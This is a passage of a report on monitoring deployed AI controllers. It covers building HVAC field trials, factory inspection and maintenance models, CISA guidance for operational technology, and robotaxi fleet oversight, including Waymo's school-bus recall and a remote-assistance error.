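While those standards are in preparation, field trials are the best evidence of how supervision works in practice. Several teams have run learned heating and cooling controllers in real buildings, but mostly for only weeks or months.

### Learned control in real buildings

Most of these controllers use reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to maximise a score, such as the negative of energy use. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two early trials by DeepMind, Google and Trane, a supplier of building controls, one at a university's chiller plant and one at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues,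 2025) reports a trial in which a learned controller heated an occupied house in Indiana for a month. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that was connected to 104 air-conditioning units in a hotel in September 2026, so far only in shadow mode.

| | Two chiller plants (Luo and colleagues) | House (Mulayim and colleagues) | Hotel (Ali and colleagues) |
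|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI set | Twelve settings every five minutes, including water temperatures, flows and numbers of pumps | The thermostat setpoint, every hour | Proposed valve positions, every five minutes |
| Limits | 59 rules on commands and 24 on predicted readings | No setpoint below 17 °C | A valve may move at most 10 percentage points per step |
| What the team logged | Plant sensors, energy and commands | Indoor temperature, heating power and complaints | Readings, proposals and abnormal events |
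| When the AI was off | Alternate days, and after a large violation or when no command met the limits | About seven days, over five failures of connections or measurements | Always; it has not yet controlled a valve |
| Result | 9% and 13% less energy, over three months each | 20.9% less energy, or 8.0% without the effect of cooler rooms | No comfort or energy result yet |

At the chiller plants, the AI generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings for each decision. Ten neural networks predicted each combination's energy use over the next 15 minutes, along with the 24 readings that had limits. The AI discarded a combination if the average prediction plus one standard deviation crossed a limit. With a limit of 7.2 °C, for example, a predicted water temperature of 7.0 °C would fail if the standard deviation was 0.3 °C. The AI usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest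 predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In 5% of decisions, it deliberately tried a promising combination with less certain predictions. The log should mark these decisions, about 14 in a full day, so that an investigator doesn't mistake an experiment for an error.

The ordinary rule-based controller ran each plant until an operator flipped a switch to let the AI take over. The ordinary controller took over again automatically if the AI broke a limit by more than a tolerated amount or found no permitted command. After a manual shutdown, somebody had to flip the switch again. Sometimes the AI found no permitted command because the limits contradicted one another. The building managers could recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write all their limits as inequalities. Some limits were so tight that the ordinary controller broke them too, so checking a new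 set of limits against the old controller's records is worth doing before counting violations as AI errors.

Early versions of the AI's model also had a serious fault that their prediction scores didn't reveal. The ordinary controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so the models learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, without using the commands. Their predictions were accurate, but they couldn't be used to distinguish good commands from bad ones. The team found the fault by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. For example, switching from two chillers to one at low load should save energy. The team combined dozens of these comparisons into one score, which became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

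Ali and colleagues had a similar problem with a simulator built from a hotel's records. In the simulator, valve opening and energy use moved in opposite directions for 26 of 45 units, although they rose together in the raw data. The team has since replaced the simulator with training on recorded data. The same weakness seems common in data centre research. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that researchers rarely connect prediction accuracy to the energy saved.

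The savings of 9% and 13% are good evidence that learned control can work, but they don't show that it keeps working. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two field experiments, not a lasting rollout. The team also retrained the model every day and fixed its software during the trials. Savings at one site grew over time, and the team couldn't tell whether the cause was more data, the software fixes or cooler autumn weather.

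Other trials have been as short or shorter. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a two-month cooling season in which a learned controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. A table in *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 22-day office trial with savings of "up to 33%", which gives the maximum but not the average.

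### What the signals in a building can show

A temperature sensor captures only part of comfort. The people in the Indiana house could fill in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable, and they did so three times. Two of those times, the setpoint and the indoor temperature were both 18 °C, as they had requested for that hour, so a temperature alarm would not have gone off. Over the month the house averaged 18.3 °C, compared with a preferred average of 19.5 °C. A standard comfort formula predicted that 13.5% of people would be dissatisfied, above the 10% that practitioners usually accept.

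Complaints are also an imperfect way to monitor a controller, because an empty floor produces none and a crowded meeting room gets warm whichever controller is running. Humidity needs a separate sensor, as in the hospital's operating theatres. At the two chiller plants, the claim that comfort stayed the same depends on how well the building managers' limits reflect comfort.

Frequent starts and stops wear out equipment and can be a sign that the controller keeps reversing its decisions. Luo and colleagues didn't let chillers switch on and off more than once every two hours, and used written rules to choose the number of chillers because the learned model looked only 15 minutes ahead. But a raw count of starts can be misleading. In similar weather, one chiller used less energy than two at a load of about 700 kW, but two used less than one at about 2,800 kW. If the load keeps crossing the point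 where a second chiller saves energy, even a good controller will switch more often. Engineers should therefore compare starts on days with similar loads.

A valve is saturated when it is fully open or fully closed and can have no further effect. The hotel's learned controller had never trained on one type of fan-coil unit, a small unit that cools a single room, and it kept proposing extreme valve positions for those units. This showed up in shadow mode, before any valve moved, and the team now wants saturation below 10% in the next version. However, a fully open valve may be correct on the hottest afternoon of the year, and the valve's position is irrelevant when the fan is off. The fan was off in 23% of the fan-coil readings, although the hotel's earlier records had shown the fans as always on. Monitoring therefore has to include whether the fan is running.

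When operators take control away from the AI, the log needs to record why, because the reason matters as much as the count. Luo's team sometimes discovered a data fault only because the AI had lost control of the plant, but the AI can also lose control because of contradictory limits or an operator's unease.

Hand-backs can also distort the measured savings. Suppose the AI saves 15% in the 80 hours it runs, and operators switch it off for the 20 hardest hours. If hourly energy use is roughly constant, the building saves 12% over the 100 hours the AI was meant to run. The analysis of the Indiana house excluded days with interruptions, leaving 23 of about 30. If the house saved nothing on the excluded days, the 20.9% saving would fall to about 16% for the whole month.

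#### Faulty sensors and missing commands

Luo and colleagues found missing data, stuck sensors, sudden jumps, impossible values and mismatched units. They could also test for drift using the existing sensors, because when a single chiller runs, the sensor at its outlet should agree with the one in the common supply pipe. At times the chiller's sensor read 1.1 °C higher than the pipe's. The AI learned to allow for this by setting the chiller to 8.3 °C, which gave a reading of 7.2 °C in the pipe, the warmest permitted.

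The paper presents this as a useful discovery by the AI, but it creates two risks for an operator. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same setpoint will produce water 1.1 °C above the limit until the model relearns. Recalibration therefore needs the same checks as a software update. The disagreement between the sensors also doesn't show which one is wrong. If the pipe's sensor was reading low, the water was at 8.3 °C all along, and the AI was exceeding the limit without any record of it.

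Commands can also be lost. Suppose the controller sends a setpoint of 20 °C, but the connection drops and the thermostat stays at 18 °C. If the log records 20 °C, a controller that learns in operation will wrongly learn that a setpoint of 20 °C barely warms the house. Mulayim and colleagues recommend reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data for learning. They also found that a parameter in their controller's model of the house had taken a physically impossible value, implying that sunshine cools the rooms. The controller still saved energy, so the error would not have shown up in the bill or the indoor temperature, but a range check on the parameters would have caught it.

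### Energy against a weather-adjusted baseline

A lower energy bill may just mean a cooler summer. To estimate what the old controller would have used in the same weather, engineers fit a baseline to days when it was in charge. A simple one for cooling is

E = a + b × max(T − T₀, 0),

where E is the day's energy use, T is the average outdoor temperature, and T₀ is the temperature above which the building needs extra cooling. Suppose a is 4,000 kWh, b is 250 kWh per degree and T₀ is 20.25 °C, the value that Ali and colleagues found for their second hotel. On a day that averages 28.25 °C, the baseline is 4,000 + 250 × 8 = 6,000 kWh. If the meter shows 5,400 kWh, the apparent saving is 10%.

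One day proves little because baselines have errors. The hotel's baseline also used humidity and other features, and 7 to 11 months after training its typical daily error was still 8.6% to 13.1% of average use. High and low days partly cancel, so longer periods do better. Ali and colleagues use a formula from Guideline 14, a guide to measuring savings from ASHRAE, the US society of heating and cooling engineers. It gives the relative uncertainty of a saving as

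U = 1.26 × t × CV × √[(n/n′)(1 + 2/n)/m] / F.

Here CV is the typical daily error as a share of average use, F is the fraction of energy saved, n is the number of baseline days, m is the number of days under the new controller, and t sets the confidence level. The ratio n/n′ corrects for the correlation between consecutive days, and is about 5.7 if that correlation is 0.7.

An engineer needs about 27 days to measure a true saving of 10% to within ±5 percentage points at 68% confidence, given a daily error of 8.6% and a year of baseline data. At 95% confidence, the same precision takes about 15 weeks. Measuring a 5% saving with the same relative precision takes four times as many days. Many published trials are too short to confirm a modest saving with this method.

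The formula covers random error but not a lasting change in the building. The hotel's baseline matched total energy use to within 0.07% over one 46-day period but was off by 7.9% over a different 43-day period, more than the team's limit of 5%. In December 2025 the hotel used 26% more energy than a year earlier for the same peak heat and moisture in the outdoor air. Such a shift might come from more guests, a fault or a change in how staff run the plant, and its effect on the baseline is nearly as large as the savings Luo's team measured. Retraining the baseline on more recent days under the old controller cut the error in the total from 6.05% to 1.38% on a common test period. But once the AI runs every day, there is no new data from the old controller to train on. An operator who wants to keep verifying the savings should return the building to the old controller for a few days each season.

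The team can't calculate an energy result for the first hotel because its energy meter hasn't been repaired yet.

Alternating controllers makes the savings estimate depend much less on a model. Luo's team switched between the AI and the ordinary controller every day and dropped the first two hours of data after each switch. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time spent in it. The AI saved most in cool weather at low load, so a trial run only in spring would overstate the savings for August.

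#### Savings that come from elsewhere

Energy use can also fall because the controller delivers less heating or cooling. The learned controller in Indiana saved 20.9% (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%) after adjustment for outdoor temperature alone, but 8.0% (4.1% to 11.9%) after adjustment for the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. More than half of the 20.9% therefore seems to come from keeping the house colder. With the second adjustment, a conventional optimiser in the same house saved 11.3%, which is not significantly different from the learned controller's 8.0%. The comparison days came from a winter two years earlier, so changes in the household could have affected the result.

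Testing an AI heating controller in only part of a building can overstate its savings, because heat from neighbouring spaces may replace some of the heating it cuts. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (Khabbazi and Kircher, 2026) gives the example of a heated room that loses 45 watts to the outdoors for every degree of temperature difference and exchanges 90 watts per degree with the space next door. If the AI lowers the room's temperature by 1 °C, the room needs 135 watts less heat. The space next door then needs 90 watts more to maintain its temperature, so the building saves only 45 watts. In the paper's simulation of five cold days, the room's heating cost fell by $1.83, but the building's fell by only $0.62.

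Once prices are steady, none of the apparent saving in a room with no outside walls is real. The problem is widespread. Of 80 published field trials in commercial buildings, 46 controlled only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly corrected for heat from adjacent rooms. A hotel that tests a controller on one floor should also meter the floors above and below.

### Three kinds of factory AI

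Factory monitoring rarely has to account for the weather, but its ground truth depends heavily on the task. The numbers in the following examples are invented.

#### Visual inspection

For an inspection model, the ground truth is the real condition of the part. An X-ray or a second inspector can establish it within minutes, whereas a customer may take months to report a defect. Many factories recheck only the parts that the model rejects, so they find the good parts it rejected but not the defective parts it accepted.

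A silent failure typically looks like an improvement. For example, if oil mist slowly clouds the lens of a camera that inspects castings, fine cracks fade from the images. The rejection rate might drop from 2% to 1.5%, which would appear in the production report as better quality. Nobody would have a reason to complain until customers returned the cracked castings.

The random audits used to measure drift would find the missed cracks eventually, but sending castings with known cracks through the station is quicker. Suppose the factory sends 20 each shift, and the model normally catches 95% of them. If the alarm sounds at four or more misses, it would give a false alarm in about 1.6% of shifts when the model is working normally. If the clouded lens cuts the catch rate to 80%, the alarm has a 59% chance of sounding in the first shift and an 83% chance of sounding within two.

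Unlike replayed images, physical test parts check the lighting, the lens and the arm that removes rejected parts. But they cover only the kinds of crack someone thought to include, and the supplier must not train the model on them. They also need a permanent mark and a count at the end of each shift, because a lost one could reach a customer as a cracked casting.

#### Predictive maintenance

When a maintenance model forecasts that a part will fail, factory staff try to prevent the failure. If they replace a bearing today, nobody will know whether it would have failed within 30 days.

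Suppose a factory has 200 pumps, of which 12 a year would fail without any forecasts. Once a month, a model predicts which pumps will fail in the next 30 days. Over a year it makes 2,400 forecasts, correctly predicts nine of the 12 failures and raises 48 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of about 2%. Staff replace the bearings in all 57 flagged pumps, and none of them fails. The 48 false alarms look the same as the nine correct predictions in the maintenance records. If the false-alarm rate doubled, the factory would replace another 48 healthy bearings a year, and its records would wrongly show 48 more prevented breakdowns.

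Missed failures are visible but accumulate slowly. If the model deteriorates and catches three failures a year instead of nine, breakdowns will rise from three a year to nine. In the first quarter, that means about two breakdowns instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Retraining can make the problem worse. If the nine pumps that would have failed are labelled "no failure", the next version will learn that their vibration was harmless. It will learn to repeat the 48 mistakes if all 57 pumps are labelled as failures because the model flagged them. Replaced parts need a separate "outcome unknown" label.

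Inspecting the old part is usually the best substitute for the missing outcome. A technician can cut open each removed bearing and record its wear within a few days. However, a worn bearing would not necessarily have failed within 30 days, and might have run for another year. For pumps that have a standby and can fail without danger, the factory could also delay a random fifth of the replacements and measure vibration daily in the meantime. This would produce real outcomes but allow a few breakdowns.

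#### Learned control of a process or robot

In process control, the ground truth is often a laboratory result. Suppose a learned controller sets the steam flow to a distillation column that makes two tonnes of product an hour. The laboratory tests a sample every eight hours, and each analysis takes two hours, so up to 20 tonnes of impure product could accumulate before anyone finds out. Between results, the controller relies on a soft sensor's estimate of the purity.

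The controller can fail silently by choosing settings at which the soft sensor overestimates purity. It looks for the lowest steam flow at which the estimated purity is acceptable, and some settings qualify only because the estimate is too high. The soft sensor can therefore be much less accurate at the chosen settings than it was in testing. The chiller plant's AI similarly found a setpoint that depended on a miscalibrated sensor. Engineers should calculate the soft sensor's error separately for the settings the controller chooses, and hold each batch until the laboratory has confirmed its purity.

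The next machine can provide ground truth on a robot's work within seconds by checking whether the part fits. But retries can hide a decline in the robot's performance. Suppose a robot used to seat 97% of castings at the first attempt and now seats 90%. A second attempt succeeds with nearly all the rest, so output hardly changes. The failure detectors developed for robot models may warn of a bad attempt while it is happening. Tracking the long-term trend requires only a count of first-attempt successes from the gripper's log.

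### The December 2025 guidance

The joint guidance CISA published in December 2025 is the most direct official advice on AI in operational technology. Nine agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK wrote it for owners of critical infrastructure. They advise owners to understand the risks of AI, decide whether they need it, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes. The guidance is voluntary and doesn't override existing law.

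The monitoring guidance starts with an inventory of every AI component and everything that relies on one. Operators should log the inputs and outputs of these components and define a known good state to restore if something goes wrong.

The AI should also have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of people and other machines. If a learned controller sends setpoints through an operator's account, an investigator can't tell whether the controller or the operator chose them. A separate account also makes it possible to block the AI without locking out the operator. But the identity alone doesn't prove that the AI was in control. When Ali and colleagues tested their hotel system, 78 of 104 units reported that the AI was active while the software was withholding its commands. A log should record what the equipment received as well as the stated sender.

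The agencies want operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control when performance or safety falls too low, but they don't suggest any values. The thresholds in the building trials varied widely. At the chiller plants, a single violation beyond the tolerance was enough to trigger the return. At the hotel, a unit is taken out of active control when its measured violation rate reaches 60%. In a simulation of one unit, the existing controller had comfort violations 57.4% of the time, so a much stricter rule might have excluded that controller too. Operators should base the threshold on the harm a violation causes and on the existing controller's record.

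The guidance tells operators to find out how often the AI's alarms give false positives and false negatives, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true ones. For the 200 pumps, this comparison gives more than five false flags for every real one, even though the model wrongly flags only 2% of healthy pumps.

#### Its predictive-maintenance example

The guidance works through a fictional case in which an owner considers AI for an industrial generator. The targets are to detect failures 30 days ahead, cut downtime by 25%, cut maintenance costs by 15% and improve overall equipment effectiveness by 10%. Alarms must rarely be false and must give enough context for someone to act.

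Setting such targets before buying anything is good practice, and so is requiring context. But the only risk included in the example is that the owner might replace equipment too early. It omits missed failures, which could be more dangerous, and how the owner would recognise a false alarm after replacing the part. "Rare" also needs a number. An owner could add limits on missed failures and yearly false alarms, and a rule that a technician inspects every part removed.

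A second example is a maintenance model that can read plant data but can't change anything. Its monitoring includes statistical checks for unusual predictions, live dashboards within the operators' existing screens, a timestamped log of inputs and outputs, and regular attempts to attack the system. The statistical checks would detect a sudden jump from about five flagged pumps a month to 30, but not a month in which the model flagged the wrong five.

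#### People and explanations

The guidance recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Human review suits a pump maintenance forecast, because a technician has days to inspect the pump. A person can't approve each movement of a fast robot arm, so the arm has to be made safe with fixed limits and independent sensors, which the guidance also mentions. The guidance says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

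Staff should learn to check the AI's output by other means, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This also maintains the skills they will need when the AI is off. Owners should ask suppliers for a way to disable AI features, and for notice if a supplier finds that its AI can give improper advice.

The agencies encourage operators to request explanations of AI outputs and to explore tools that produce them, but call it an "open question" whether those techniques are adequate for operational technology. Their caution is fair, because an explanation is weak evidence until someone has tested it against the model's behaviour.

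#### Getting monitoring data out of the plant

Every connection that carries monitoring data out of a plant could let an attacker in. The guidance therefore recommends systems that push data out of the control network over systems that let outside software in to fetch it. When data has to go to a business network, it recommends one-way transfer through a staging area whose contents the plant can audit.

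With one-way transfer out of the plant, a monitor outside can't command a fallback, so any monitor that has to act within minutes should run inside, next to the PLC. The outside monitor can look for slow drift or compare several sites. It can't request lost records, but numbering the records lets the receiver find the gaps, and sending each record twice will fill most of them. A staging area that releases data every 15 minutes can delay detection by up to 15 minutes.

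Network capacity also limits how much data a plant can send. In the generator example, data collection can use at most 80% of the network's bandwidth. On a one-gigabit-per-second connection, that is 100 megabytes a second, but the four robot cameras in the logging example produce 240 megabytes a second. The plant could calculate image statistics and activation distances on site and send only those, the model's outputs and a small sample of images.

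Any summary limits what engineers can find out later. Averages, like slow sampling, can hide a brief sensor fault. If a sensor reads 30% instead of 78% for five seconds, the one-minute average is still 74%. Sending the minimum, the maximum and the number of missing readings with each average would reveal the fault and add little data.

Ground truth is often recorded on the other side of the barrier. Customer returns are in a business database, for example, while the inspection images are in the plant. If the exported records include each casting's serial number, engineers outside the plant can match returns to inspections. Engineers then have to send a corrected threshold back into the plant through the normal change procedure, which is slower than a live connection but records who approved the change.

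Exporting data also creates a security risk. According to the guidance, temperatures, pressures and flows can reveal what a plant is doing, and a model trained on them may retain that information for longer than the plant would have kept the readings. This is another reason to export only the data that a named monitor needs.

### How the two settings differ

| | Buildings | Factories |
|---|---|---|
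| Speed of harm | Usually minutes to hours, because rooms and water change temperature slowly | Under a second for a robot, hours for an impure batch, months for a missed crack |
| Ground truth | Room conditions within about an hour; energy savings after weeks | Seconds for a misplaced part, hours for a laboratory result, perhaps never for a replaced bearing |
| Staffing | Often one technician with other duties, and sometimes nobody on site at night | Workers near the machines on every shift, but busy with production |
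| Comparable units | Usually one central plant, though a hotel may have hundreds of room units | Often several identical stations, robots or pumps |

Harm in a building develops slowly enough for a person to respond, but with few staff, there may be no one there to do so. An automatic return to a fixed setpoint is a cheap way to solve much of this problem, because most buildings can run on one for days. A factory robot may not have a harmless default, and it needs protection that works without anyone's attention. Nearby workers can't do much about a collision, but they may notice the robot repeating a grasp or making an unfamiliar noise before the problem shows up on a chart.

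A team can learn the effect of an update faster when it has more comparable units. In a factory, it can compare updated stations with the others, but in a building with one chiller plant it has to compare different days. Even if the building has hundreds of room units, a test on half the rooms affects the other half, because they share the same chilled water and exchange heat through their walls. A company that owns 30 similar hotels can learn faster by comparing them, provided that it records the same signals in each.

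## Monitoring vehicle fleets

A robotaxi company has far more comparable units than the owner of 30 hotels. Its thousands of cars run nearly the same software, so they are in effect copies of one driver, and they send data to the same engineers. The engineers can find a rare fault sooner because any car might encounter it, but every car has the fault until they fix it.

### What a fleet adds

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the side of the bus, is extended. If a software fault made a car pass such a bus once in 10,000 encounters, and each car encountered one every other school day, a single car would average one violation in 20,000 school days, or more than a century. A fleet of 2,000 such cars would have 1,000 encounters each school day and average one violation every ten school days, so its engineers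 could notice the fault within a term.

A fleet also exposes the public to a fault more often than a single vehicle would. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was driving about two million miles a week in October 2025, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) from NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. At that pace, a fault that occurs once every 100,000 miles would occur about 20 times a week.

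Traffic fines also affect fleets differently from human drivers. A school district police officer in Austin, quoted by the Texas Tribune (2026), said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas the Waymos "were not learning". Ticketing one robotaxi doesn't change how it drives until engineers release new software, which changes the whole fleet.

Pooled miles are weaker evidence than they seem because the cars run the same software and can fail in the same situations. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. If they all met the same layout of cones, an engineer estimating how often the software misreads a work zone should count the incidents as closer to one failure than seven. But the cars can also share a map, so as soon as one enters a closed lane, the company can mark the lane and route the others away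 from it.

### Signals from the road

Besides crashes, fleet engineers track more frequent events, and each signal has a weakness:

| Signal | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | Late detection or poor prediction | A car that never detects a hazard doesn't brake |
| Disagreement between sensors | A dirty camera or a misaligned laser scanner | Sensors can agree and both be wrong |
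| Rule violations | Illegal driving that causes no crash | The check may rely on the car having recognised the sign or signal |
| Remote-assistance requests | Situations the software can't resolve | A confident error produces no request |
| Near misses | Danger that luck or another driver averted | Distances and speeds come from the car's own perception |
| Crashes per mile | Actual harm | Slow to accumulate, and dependent on the type of road |

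If an update cuts hard braking from five to three events per 1,000 miles, the cars may be anticipating hazards better, or they may no longer be reacting to some pedestrians. Engineers can check by comparing how closely the cars passed people before and after the update.

Crash rates should be calculated separately for each type of road. Suppose a fleet has 4 crashes per million miles on city streets and 1 per million on freeways. If it switches from driving only in cities to driving half its miles on freeways, its average falls from 4 to 2.5 without any improvement in the software. Even if the city rate rose to 5, the average would still fall to 3.

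A fleet can also have good crash figures overall and still have a specific fault. CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* reports that Waymo responded to the wider inquiry by saying it had achieved a fivefold reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers. That may be true, but the figure is an average over driving that mostly doesn't involve school buses.

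#### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement is a switch from automated to human driving, made by a safety driver or requested by the software. The number of miles between disengagements depends heavily on where and how a company tests, so it is not a direct measure of reliability. A company that averages 2,000 miles between disengagements downtown may have better software than one that averages 20,000 on quiet suburban roads.

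A company can improve its disengagement figure by telling safety drivers to intervene later, which makes testing more dangerous. A precautionary intervention near a school also counts the same as one that prevents a crash. Engineers can separate the two by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. But they cannot find errors the driver didn't notice this way, because those do not lead to a disengagement. Once nobody sits in the driver's seat, disengagements by a safety driver fall to zero whether or not the software has improved.

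### The school-bus case

According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 sometimes caused its cars to stop for a school bus and then drive on while the stop arm was still out. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and it had not caused this behaviour before. The release changed a different part of the software, which predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a stopped car sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on.

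The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove past the bus's extended arm. Waymo found this event through field monitoring, and its engineers later identified it as the first known case of the fault.

On the same date, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. This may have been a separate event, since the two descriptions differ. A media report about the Atlanta incident prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In its opening summary, NHTSA counted that one report and none from the manufacturer, but judged earlier incidents highly likely.

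The news from Atlanta also led Austin's school district to review video from its buses' stop-arm cameras. Its bus drivers had not reported any violations by Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras had recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November.

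Meanwhile, Waymo's engineers were analysing why its cars were passing extended stop arms more often, and in October they found the cause. On 30 October the company's Field Safety Committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule. The new software reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event.

The district wrote to Waymo on 20 November, asking it to stop driving during the hours when children board and leave buses. Four days later, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked the company whether it had complied, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). A district spokesman told CBS News that Waymo had refused to stop. By 1 December, the district had issued a 20th citation.

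Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles, and the company filed the recall on 10 December. A recall is a formal declaration of a safety defect and doesn't require anyone to bring a car in. All the cars already had the new software.

Violations continued, and the district had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, according to School Transportation News. Federal investigators added another incident, from 25 March, to their inquiry (Talk 1370).

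#### The November 2026 query

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, lists the query as RQ26006, opened on 6 November. NHTSA opened it because "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The agency will assess the remedy and look for the causes of the later incidents. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

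The remedy may have worked even if most incidents came after it, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while nearly a year has passed since the remedy. Suppose there were 20 violations in 100,000 encounters before the fix and 30 in a million afterwards. Then 60% of the violations came after the fix, even though the rate fell from 2 to 0.3 per 10,000 encounters.

To distinguish that from a failed fix, investigators need to know how many buses the cars encountered. In December 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked Waymo for each vehicle's count. The total number of incidents in the new query is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny, so outsiders can't calculate an incident rate.

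Waymo's reply is also hard to interpret. The period without citations includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A car can be cited only if someone recorded it, so the absence of citations shows little about places where buses have no cameras.

A lower rate would not show that the recall dealt with every cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had 19 violations on video by 14 November, so some of the others may have had a different cause that the recall didn't correct. One incident in January involved something more than the recalled fault.

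### Remote assistance

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car. The person answers questions or suggests a path, and the car continues to drive itself. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how remote assistance went wrong in Austin.

On the morning of 12 January, a school bus stopped on a two-way street with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. The car sent a remote agent in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended arms without hitting anyone. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo moved. The preliminary report doesn't explain the agent's answer, and the investigation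 is open.

The car's monitoring worked, since it stopped in time and requested help about the right thing. A person then gave the wrong answer, which turned a safe stop into a violation. Changing the software so that the car no longer moves to get out of a bus's way can't prevent this if the car still acts on a person's wrong answer.

A fleet's statistics could also fail to show the incident. A dashboard that tracks response times would show that the agent answered promptly and the car was soon moving again. If the company's software treated the agent's answer as the ground truth, its check for rule violations would find that the car had legally passed a bus without active signals.

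A company can measure its agents' reliability by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into their work. If the agents answered 600 test questions about buses without an error, their error rate would probably be below 0.5%, by the 3/n rule. A fleet that sends them 200 questions about buses a day could still get one wrong answer a day. Experiments on human supervision suggest that people who nearly always give the same answer may stop looking closely, so the test questions should include many buses with active signals.

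The car could also require stronger evidence before moving than before staying still. For example, it could wait until its own cameras show that the stop arm has retracted, regardless of the agent's answer. A bus with a broken stop arm would then hold up the car, but the agent could refer such a case to a second person.

NHTSA has asked Waymo for the criteria that the car and the remote agent use to decide whether the car may proceed, the time of each request, and video of the agent's involvement. A Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how companies use remote agents, according to School Bus Fleet.

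Remote human agents can help after a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo braked but struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Helping after a crash is a better use of remote agents than answering a question that needs a correct answer while children are crossing.

### How many clean encounters are enough

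Suppose again that the old software passed one stopped bus in 10,000, and that the fleet has 1,000 encounters each school day. By the 3/n rule, the fleet needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation, or 30 school days, to show with 95% confidence that the new rate is lower. To show that the rate has fallen at least tenfold, it needs about 300,000, or 300 school days, which is more than one and a half school years.

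| Claim about the new rate | Clean encounters needed | School days |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 (lower than before) | 30,000 | 30 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 (at least a tenfold fall) | 300,000 | 300 |

A short period without violations is very weak evidence that the update reduced them. After ten school days the fleet has had 10,000 encounters, and there is a 37% chance of no violations in that time even if the update changed nothing. One violation raises the first requirement from 30,000 encounters to about 47,000.

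Only encounters in which the fault can occur should count, as with the hospital's humid days. Waymo's fault appeared when a car yielded to a bus and then calculated that it was blocking the way. If that happens mainly on narrow streets, 30,000 encounters on wide roads are poor evidence that the fault is fixed. Cars running an update released in July would encounter few school buses while schools are closed.

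Austin's numbers allow a rough comparison of this kind, though they don't include a count of encounters. The district recorded 19 violations in the twelve and a half weeks up to 14 November and five more by mid-January. If about three of the later weeks were holidays, the rate fell from 1.5 a week to 0.9. With so few violations, a fall at least that large would happen by chance about one time in four. The number of Waymo cars in the city may also have changed, so these counts aren't enough to tell whether the November software helped.

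Replay, simulation and staged tests with real buses can supply some evidence sooner, but they cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin school district to collect data on different light patterns and conditions.

### What outside observers can see

A car checks its own behaviour using its own perception. If its cameras miss a school bus's stop arm in low sun, the log will show that it legally passed a parked bus. The car will also leave the encounter out of its count of stopped school buses, and the company's violation rate will look better than it should.

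A camera on a school bus films passing cars while the stop arm is out, so it can record a violation regardless of what the car's software recognised. A good monitor needs this independence, which here comes from equipment that the school district installed to record violations by human drivers.

Bus cameras cover only the buses that carry them, somebody has to review the video, and the video doesn't show why a car moved. The Austin district identified the pattern only after hearing about Atlanta. It also mails each citation to the vehicle's owner, and the same fault may recur the next morning, before the citation arrives.

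The two sources are more useful together. If a district shared the time and place of every stop, the company could search its logs for cars that were nearby and find encounters that the cars never recognised.

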